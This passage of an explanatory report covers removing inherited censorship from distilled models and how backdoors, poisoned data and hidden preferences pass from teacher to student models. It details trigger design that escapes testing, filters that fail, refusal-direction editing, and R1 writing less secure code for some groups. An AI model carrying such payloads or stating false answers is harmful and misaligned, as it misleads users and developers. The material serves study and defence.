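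The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question 20 times to establish what a good answer should contain. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed, more than 1,500 in total. For a question about the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, the resulting list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

Each model then answered each question ten times, and Gemini recorded whether each answer stated, contradicted or omitted each fact. Over the ten answers, a fact counted as stated if the model got it right more often than it contradicted it. The researchers also tried several ways of changing the form of the prompt, without supplying any of the facts, to see how much more a model could state. This table gives the best result from those attempts:

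| Model | Refusals (%) | Answers that contradict a fact (%) | Facts stated over ten ordinary answers (%) | Facts stated with the best change of prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1 | 37.6 | 26.1 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4 | 36.6 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 45.4 | 26.5 | 60.9 |
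| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 0.0 | 3.9 | 97.8 | not tested |

R1-0528 refused only about one question in six, but even over ten attempts it stated just a quarter of the facts. More than a third of its answers contradicted at least one fact. Training that turned every refusal into an answer could leave those false statements unchanged, and a score such as Microsoft's 99.3 per cent wouldn't reveal them.

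The last column shows that much of the missing information is still in the weights. When the researchers changed the prompt, R1-0528 stated 92 per cent of the facts, close to the reference model's 97.8 per cent. This also makes the result for Qin Yongmin less strange, since the original R1 may already have known the facts.

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions about China. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong, counting a falsehood as worse than a refusal, so the set produces more false answers and fewer refusals than a random sample would. The list of facts comes from an American model, which has its own omissions.

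### How far honesty training closes the gap

Casademunt and colleagues then trained the two smaller Qwen3 models to be more honest in general, using examples unrelated to Chinese politics. In some examples, the operator's instructions encouraged deception and the model answered honestly anyway. In others, the model admitted that it had been deceptive earlier in the conversation. Because the examples contained none of the suppressed facts, any that the trained models stated must have come from their earlier training.

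Over ten answers, Qwen3-VL-8B went from stating 26.5 per cent of the facts to 73.2 per cent, and Qwen3-32B from 68.8 to 77.3. With GPT-4.1-mini's 97.8 per cent as the reference, the share of the gap that training closed is

(after − before) ÷ (reference − before)

This comes to about 65 per cent for the smaller model and 29 per cent for the larger. The 29 per cent may be unfairly low, because Qwen3-32B might not know everything that GPT-4.1-mini knows. If the gap is measured against the 85.9 per cent that Qwen3-32B stated after a change of prompt, training closed half of it.

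Single answers improved less. Honesty training cut Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 17.6 to 0.9 per cent, but 37 per cent of its answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 45 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the share of answers with a contradiction fell from 36.6 to 32.9 per cent. Someone who asks one of these questions once, as most users do, would still have about a one-in-three chance of reading something false.

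Part of the benefit may come from further training of any kind. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because it partly undid the censorship training. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with DeepSeek's, the model became less honest. These comparisons used only the ten tuning questions, so the results are tentative, but they suggest that training on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary questions could undo some of the benefit of honesty training.

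The study also suggests that developers could screen out false answers before retraining without relying on another company's model. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 80.9 per cent of its untruthful answers and only 8.3 per cent of its truthful ones. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged a larger share of its untruthful answers, but also 29 per cent of its truthful ones. Screening this way would still miss about a fifth of Qwen3-32B's untruthful answers.

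### Editing the weights directly

Retraining a model the size of R1 is expensive, and Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers cannot afford it. A cheaper method, abliteration, edits the model's weights without relying on a large set of new answers. It builds on research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request.

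To find the direction, one averages the activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and takes the difference. If r is that difference, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each weight matrix W that adds to those activations with

W′ = W − r·rᵀ·W

For any input x, the output W′x has no component along r, since rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − rᵀWx = 0. The edited parts of the model can therefore no longer add the refusal signal to its activations.

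Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of the two Qwen3 models that other people had edited in this way and then lightly retrained to repair any damage. They reasoned that a model might handle a question about Tiananmen much as it handles a dangerous request, so removing the refusal direction might make the question seem harmless. They expected the method to remove most of the censorship on questions a model always refuses.

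It isn't obvious how deleting the refusal direction could correct a false statement, because a model that claims China has always protected Uyghur culture isn't refusing. Yang and colleagues found more slant and fewer refusals in newer Qwen models, so the method would probably achieve less on them. It would also weaken refusals of dangerous requests, because those refusals define the direction. Microsoft's approach of training on blocked topics and safety together takes more compute but avoids this problem.

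Another method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations while it runs. With this method, Qwen3-32B stated 84.9 per cent of the facts over ten answers, more than it did after honesty training, but Qwen3-VL-8B stated only 39.5 per cent. The best method differed even between two models from the same family, and none of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers.

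### A retrained student and its compressed copy

Perplexity also applied its training to DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, the clearest case of removing censorship from a student rather than from R1 itself. On the company's own test, the training removed almost all of the student's censorship. Perplexity reports almost no effect on other abilities, with scores on five public benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge each changing by at most 0.3 points.

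The Llama student may have needed less correction than R1. Casademunt and colleagues left the original Llama student out of their study because it stated falsehoods far less often than R1 did. They suggest this is because Llama was uncensored before distillation. If so, DeepSeek's data taught the student to refuse and recite but replaced little of what Llama would otherwise have said about the same subjects. A student built on Qwen may need more correction, because its base model's censorship would remain even if the developer removed everything the student had learned from R1.

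The best-documented failure to remove censorship also involves this student. Rager and colleagues tested two copies of the retrained Llama. One stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit format, and the other had its weights compressed to 8 bits, a process called quantisation, to use less memory. The 16-bit copy refused none of the politically sensitive topics, but the 8-bit copy refused ten groups of them, including Taiwan and human rights. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

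When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy left its reasoning section empty and repeated R1's stock apology. The 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and then described the protests. The 8-bit copy's refusal matches R1's so closely that compression seems to have brought back the old behaviour rather than damaged the model generally.

A simple form of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

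stored weight = Δ · round(w / Δ)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and the format allows 127 steps on each side of zero, the step size Δ is about 0.0039. A weight that retraining moved from 0.0100 to 0.0112 would be stored as 0.0118 both before and after, so the change would disappear. Other weights would cross a rounding boundary and move by a whole step, which exaggerates the change. The compressed model would contain a noisy version of the retraining.

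This noise could bring censorship back if the original behaviour was still in the weights and the retraining had only just suppressed it. That is plausible for models trained on R1's outputs, because whether they censor depends heavily on whether they begin to reason, and a small shift in a few probabilities might change that. But Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and different ways of compressing the model could give different results.

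Rager and colleagues also found similar censorship in the service that Perplexity sells to programmers. An engineer at the company confirmed that the service was running the compressed version, whereas Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues used the same service for their test but don't give the date, so their result of zero may apply only to the service after the fix.

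People who download a model may face the same problem, since many run quantised copies, which are compressed to save memory. Perplexity's page for the full-size R1-1776 links to 12 quantised versions, and Microsoft published a quantised copy of MAI-DS-R1. Testing the original weights doesn't establish how these copies behave, so a developer should repeat the censorship test on the exact copy it plans to use.

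It also helped that Rager and colleagues had the model name subjects it might refuse, tested those, and used each confirmed refusal to search for more, instead of starting from a fixed list. This method can find topics that no expert thought to include, but it only finds refusals. Combining it with a factual check like the one by Casademunt and colleagues would cover both ways removal can fail.

### Correcting a wrong name

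A wrong name should be much easier to correct than censorship, because the right answer is a few words the developer already knows, and the model doesn't need to recover suppressed facts to give it. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, instruction training almost eliminated wrong names in the Qwen2.5 models but left some in the Llama-3.1 models.

These reductions may not come entirely from examples that state the model's name. Instruction training also teaches a model to resist jailbreaks, which Lee and colleagues used in their test, and to answer in the role of an assistant. One could isolate the effect of identity examples by training two copies of a base model on data that differ only in whether they include those examples.

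Identity training may not carry over to other languages, as it did not with the Qwen2.5 models, so a developer should include identity examples in every language it supports. The developer should also retest the model after any further training or compression, because a correct name learned from a small set of examples might be lost, as Perplexity's correction was.

A model derived from another company's model needs training examples that teach it its own name, because it has already learned to give the original model's name. R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both started from a model that calls itself DeepSeek-R1, and training them to discuss Tiananmen would not by itself teach them a new name.

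## What inherited traits show about hidden payloads

A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's data refused to discuss Taiwan, though nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. If a refusal can reach a student model without anyone planning it, so might a hidden payload, which is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model through its training data without the developer's knowledge. The best-studied kind is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A backdoored model might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain company, and ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

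This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Censorship passes to student models unusually easily, partly because of the same features that make people notice it, and a behaviour designed to escape notice lacks some of those features.

### How censorship resembles a backdoor

Like a backdoor, R1's censorship has a trigger, which is a topic, and a set response, which is a nearly fixed statement or apology. R1 behaves normally on other subjects. Ten answers added to a student model's training data were enough to make it censor the topic of Taiwan, with little effect on its benchmark scores.

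R1's censorship differs from a deliberate backdoor mainly in that its triggers are public. Anyone can list them from what Chinese censors delete. A tester who asks about Tiananmen will see the censored response within a question or two and recognise it as odd because other models answer. Someone designing a backdoor would pick a trigger that no tester would think of, and preferably a response that looks like an ordinary mistake.

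A topic can also come up in prompts by chance, unlike a secret password. A developer who collects a broad set of prompts will probably include a few about China, and the teacher's censored answers then become part of the training set. Ordinary text also contains far more material related to a topic than to a password, which may be why Conmy's Llama student picked up Qwen's censorship even without the China-related examples.

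When Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek's released students on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, the students censored almost none of them. This is weak evidence that conditional behaviour doesn't pass on easily, because the test probably started each reply with a line break that made the students reason first. If so, the line break hid their censorship, although nobody had tried to conceal it. Asking more questions will not reveal a behaviour that depends on a condition the tester has unknowingly ruled out.

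### Triggers that the student never sees

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive distillation. They took six Llama 2 models that would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used each one as a teacher for a clean Llama 2 student, which learned to match the teacher's probabilities, not just its text, on a public set of instructions called Alpaca. One teacher answered 93.3 per cent of harmful requests containing its trigger, while its student answered 2 per cent. Another teacher's trigger was a topic, the company OpenAI, which makes it the closest of the six to censorship. That teacher answered 19.3 per cent of harmful requests containing its trigger. Its student answered 5 per cent with the trigger and 2 per cent without it.

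The backdoors probably failed to transfer mainly because the trigger words appeared in about 1 per cent of Alpaca's instructions or in none, so the student had almost nothing to learn the association from. Five of the six teachers also had fairly weak backdoors, which left less to pass on.

De Muri and colleagues then studied an attacker who guesses which public dataset a developer will use. The attacker can build a trigger from common words that rarely appear together. On their own, these words shift the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the payload, too little to show in its answers but enough for a student trained to match those probabilities to learn the behaviour. Students picked it up at rates of up to about 60 per cent, sometimes even when the attacker had guessed the wrong dataset. Part of that comes from distillation itself, since students of a clean teacher also answered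 about 10 per cent of the harmful requests, or 20 per cent after training on mathematics.

Most companies that distil from a rival's product get only text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared training on a teacher's text with training on its output probabilities. The teachers had a backdoor that acted much like censorship, making them refuse almost every prompt that contained a trigger. The team trained Qwen and Gemma students on 3,000 examples, either lists of numbers or answers to general questions, and tested four triggers.

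| What the student learned from | Triggered prompts refused, average (%) | Highest rate in any student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| The teacher's number lists, as text | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| The teacher's answers, as text | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| The teacher's probabilities on number lists | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| The teacher's probabilities on general questions | 31.0 | 85.5 |

Students that learned from text were no more likely to refuse than their base models. Those trained to match the teacher's probabilities acquired the backdoor, and the highest rate came from a trigger made of common words. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the difference between training on text and training on probabilities appears in nearly every row of their results.

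The students that refused worded their refusals differently from the teacher. None of their answers contained the exact sentence the teacher produced when triggered, even those of the student that refused 85.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who knew that sentence and searched for it could therefore have declared every student clean.

By contrast, when the researchers trained a teacher on questions from a benchmark, its students' scores on that benchmark rose even if they learned only from text. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this is because such knowledge changes the teacher's output everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. This fits the earlier suspicion that censorship would leave weaker traces in unrelated data than a constant love of owls does. However, students trained on number lists gained only about three points on a graduate-level science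 test. In the one model where the researchers checked, more than half of that gain also appeared when the teacher had never seen the benchmark.

### When triggered prompts get into the training set

The picture changes if even a few of the developer's prompts contain the trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, by giving its own probability for every possible next token at each position. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the student minimises

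R = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | cₜ) · log [ q(v | cₜ) / p(v | cₜ) ]

This is the earlier Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models swapped, and the context cₜ now comes from the student's own answer. Suppose a harmful request contains the trigger. The student would begin with "Sorry" 95 per cent of the time and "Sure" 5 per cent, while the backdoored teacher would begin with "Sure" 95 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 5 per cent. The loss at that position is about 2.65, and the student can reduce it only by making "Sure" more likely. The teacher hasn't written anything in this example, and the student may never have written a harmful word.

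Fu and colleagues confirmed that a filter on the text doesn't stop this. They deleted every harmful answer the student produced and trained on the rest, and the backdoor still passed. With the trigger in only 0.5 per cent of prompts, students showed the behaviour on between 31.7 and 71.7 per cent of triggered requests, depending on the pair of models. They also compared methods on one pair, with the trigger in 2 per cent of prompts:

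| How the student learned | Behaviour with the trigger (%) | Behaviour without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher scored the student's own answers | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Student copied the teacher's text | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Student matched probabilities on the teacher's text | 61.7 | 8.3 |
| As above, with the divergence reversed | 53.3 | 16.7 |

The published margins are wide, at up to 14 points, but copying text clearly passed on the backdoor here, although it failed to in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fu and colleagues put the trigger in some of the prompts, so the teacher wrote out the bad behaviour and the student copied it. A developer who read those examples could at least see the behaviour. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a similar result for models that accept images, where a tendency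 to refuse passed through the teacher's probabilities without any written refusals. However, when very few training examples carried the trigger, the probabilities weren't enough to start the transfer.

To see what carried the signal, Fu and colleagues took each prompt with and without its trigger and averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two versions. If ℓ_T is the teacher's log-probability with the trigger and ℓ_C without it, the student learned from

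M = (ℓ_T + ℓ_C) / 2

in both cases. This keeps everything the two versions have in common and removes the difference. The gap between the student's behaviour with and without the trigger then fell almost to zero. The test is good evidence of the cause, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the pairs it needs.

A backdoor in a student need not have come from the teacher at all. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?*, with a rare two-letter string that set off a fixed refusal. They put the string into 150 of 3,000 training prompts. Some students learned from a backdoored teacher, while others learned from human-written answers, with the refusal attached to the same 150 prompts. The researchers then tried six other two-letter strings as controls. If A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and Cⱼ the rate with control string j, a model's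 selectivity is

S = A − (1/6) · Σⱼ Cⱼ

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the teacher contributed almost nothing to the Llama and Gemma students' scores. Llama students scored 0.91 with the teacher and 0.89 without it, and Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77. Only the small Qwen student's score depended heavily on the teacher, at 0.51 with it and 0.01 without it.

Students also differed from their teachers in what triggered the behaviour. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any two-letter ending, whereas their students refused 95 per cent of the time after the right string and 44 per cent after a wrong one. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end, where the training data had put it. Someone who found a teacher's trigger and tried it on a student in the wrong position could easily conclude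 that the student was safe.

### Payloads without a secret trigger

An attacker can avoid the problem of rare triggers by tying the payload to a task that the student's developer is bound to include. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) put 25 examples of this kind among the 10,000 used to train a teacher. Each was a summary of product reviews that also recommended an invented shop. The teacher then recommended the shop in 69.4 per cent of its review summaries, and a student trained on its text did so in 76.9 per cent. Neither model recommended the shop on other tasks, and both scored close to clean models on a general-knowledge test.

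The rates varied by 7 to 10 points over three runs, so the student's higher rate may have been due to chance. The increase was much clearer when the researchers spread 50 examples over many tasks. The advertisement then appeared in 5.6 per cent of the teacher's answers and 33.4 per cent of the student's on tasks that neither model had trained on.

An attacker of this kind needs little control. Chaudhari and colleagues consider a contractor who writes a few of the teacher's training examples and knows roughly what the student's developer will ask the teacher. The company that makes the teacher could be innocent. The payload must also get past the student developer's checks, and in their study it passed filters for unnatural text, bias detectors and language-model raters.

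A careful reader would probably have noticed the advertisement, though. About 500 of the student's 5,000 prompts were product reviews, so at the teacher's rate about 350 of the answers would have contained it. A developer who read twenty of the 500 summaries would have found the same unknown shop in about fourteen. Payloads that work through a common task reach the student easily because they appear often in its training data, which also makes them easier to find.

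*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), describes a payload that is harder to see. They told a teacher model to love a particular person, country or religion and to answer ordinary prompts very briefly, then removed anything that referred to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. Students trained on it acquired the preference even when they came from a different model family. After training on answers from a Gemma teacher told to love Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96 per cent of its replies to questions about favourites and Llama-3.1-8B in 74 per cent, though a newer Gemma did so in only 6 per cent. Students of an unbiased teacher never named him.

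Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none worked reliably for every target. A language-model judge that knew the target and the method removed at most 5.8 per cent of the examples, and most of the effect remained. Having another model reword every answer worked better than the researchers' description of "marginal reductions" suggests. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent, although mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

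The attack is less practical because it needs a lot of biased data. In the main experiments the biased teacher wrote every example, and in a version with a trigger it wrote half of the 50,000 examples. Stating a fondness for Reagan is also much simpler than sabotaging code, and nobody has shown that a complex harmful behaviour can be passed on this way.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a large clean dataset doesn't dilute a payload. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed. They saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments. Draganov and colleagues found that dilution did matter for their attack, in which 2,000 biased examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

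The two results may differ because the payloads do. Ordinary training data rarely contradict an explicit link between an odd trigger and a response, because the trigger almost never appears in them. But a slight bias in the wording of every answer competes with every clean answer in the set. A censored answer about Taiwan is much more like the explicit link, which is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would cancel the effect of a few dozen censored answers.

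### How many tests it takes

A tester can miss a rare behaviour in the same way that a short survey misses a rare wrong name. If one prompt in 10,000 sets the behaviour off, 1,000 random tests miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

n = log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

These 30,000 prompts would produce about three examples. A language-model judge that wrongly flagged one normal answer in 1,000 would add 30 false alarms, and someone would have to pick out the real examples. If the model showed the behaviour only half the time when triggered, the tester would need twice as many prompts.

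Censorship is far easier to find than a hidden trigger because the tester knows which subjects to ask about. If a model censors nine in ten direct questions on a subject, two questions will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. A trigger made of two particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of 2.5 billion possibilities, so random testing is almost certain to miss it. But a trigger that comes up once in 10,000 prompts would set off the behaviour about 100 times a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily, so monitoring after release can catch what testing missed.

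Asking a model about itself sometimes helps reveal a hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues asked models with the hidden preference direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" A judge suspected something was wrong in every test of the biased model, compared with 30 per cent of tests of a clean one. The same questions were much less effective at exposing models that showed the preference only after a trigger, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished either kind from the clean model.

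### What a developer can do

Choosing prompts carefully is probably the best way to protect a student model. A triggered behaviour can't appear in the teacher's outputs if the prompts never contain the trigger, and narrow prompts help to explain why CTGT's finance student stayed free of DeepSeek's censorship. Prompts that the developer writes and keeps private are safer than a popular public set, which an attacker can study in advance. But private prompts don't protect against a payload tied to the task. A bank that distils financial advice has to ask the teacher for financial advice, so it should read a good sample of the answers.

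Training on text instead of probabilities removes another way for hidden payloads to pass to the student, though the student learns somewhat less. Choosing a student from a different model family also helps, because it removes the shared weights that subliminal learning usually needs and makes full matching of probabilities awkward. But a different base does not protect against examples that openly show the behaviour, and Phantom Transfer worked across model families.

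Filters are worth using against payloads that appear in the text. They catch known phrases, and a judge can find a crude trigger. When Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on an older backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word, they caught every poisoned example. Filters can't catch a signal that exists only in the teacher's probabilities, and they do poorly against a slight bias spread over thousands of harmless answers.

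Another option is the penalty that keeps a student close to its base model early in training. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that it can also keep students from picking up a habit of style. With the penalty, students trained on mathematics solutions in French kept answering English questions in English, and still improved at mathematics. The researchers didn't test the penalty on a behaviour with a trigger.

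Records of which model or person wrote each prompt and answer make it possible to trace a payload, though they don't block it. If a teacher turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can find all the students that learned from it and retrain them without its answers. The records should cover prompts as well as answers because Sumit and colleagues' student models could learn a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples with no teacher involved. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with audits after training.

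The audit should put the same questions to the student, the base model it was trained from, and the teacher. The developer should examine any answer that changed between base and student, and can ignore oddities the base already had, which reduces false alarms. Sumit and colleagues suggest adding a student trained on the same prompts without the teacher, to separate what the teacher passed on from what the student learned from the data. None of these comparisons can reveal a trigger that the auditors don't test.

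### The dispute over backdoors in Chinese models

Semafor reported in July 2026 that American officials fear Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could extract information from their users. It added that no solid evidence had ever established this. The experiments described above don't provide such evidence, because researchers built all of those backdoors themselves to study them. A model's weights can't send data anywhere on their own, so such a backdoor would have to work through software that the model operates or code that it writes.

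The nearest thing to evidence of a hidden payload concerns code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of R1 on 50 programming tasks, using the published weights without any outside filter. CrowdStrike varied one irrelevant detail in the system prompt, whom the code was for. It tried 121 versions, ran each task five times per version, and had a language model score the results. R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no such detail and 27.2 per cent of the time for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative rise of 43 per cent that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50. Each rate rests on 250 answers, so the difference of about eight points has a margin of error of roughly seven if the answers are independent, and one figure picked out of 121 may well exaggerate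 the effect. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant changes for several terms, and less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly, so it may have inherited the pattern from R1. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training towards official positions also taught R1 to associate these groups with negative things, and that this affected its code. Another innocent possibility is that R1 learned from public code in which small activist groups had weaker security than banks.

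If CrowdStrike's explanation is correct, R1 has a conditional flaw that its developer didn't plan and may not have known about. For a company that uses the code, this is nearly as bad as sabotage. Intent is also difficult to prove from behaviour alone, because an accidental association and a deliberate backdoor could produce the same vulnerable program.

The absence of evidence for a backdoor in these models is only weak evidence that none exists. Rare triggers are so hard to find that a well-made backdoor would probably still be undiscovered. But planting one in published weights is risky, because anyone can examine them indefinitely and the company can't withdraw the copies. Officials who want to restrict these models on security grounds need a better argument than that a backdoor is possible, since one is possible in a model from any country.

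The risk also depends on how a company uses the Chinese model. Semafor notes that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, drew criticism for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A model built that way starts with any backdoors in Kimi's weights. An American base model trained on a few thousand of Kimi's answers to private, narrow prompts would be much less exposed.
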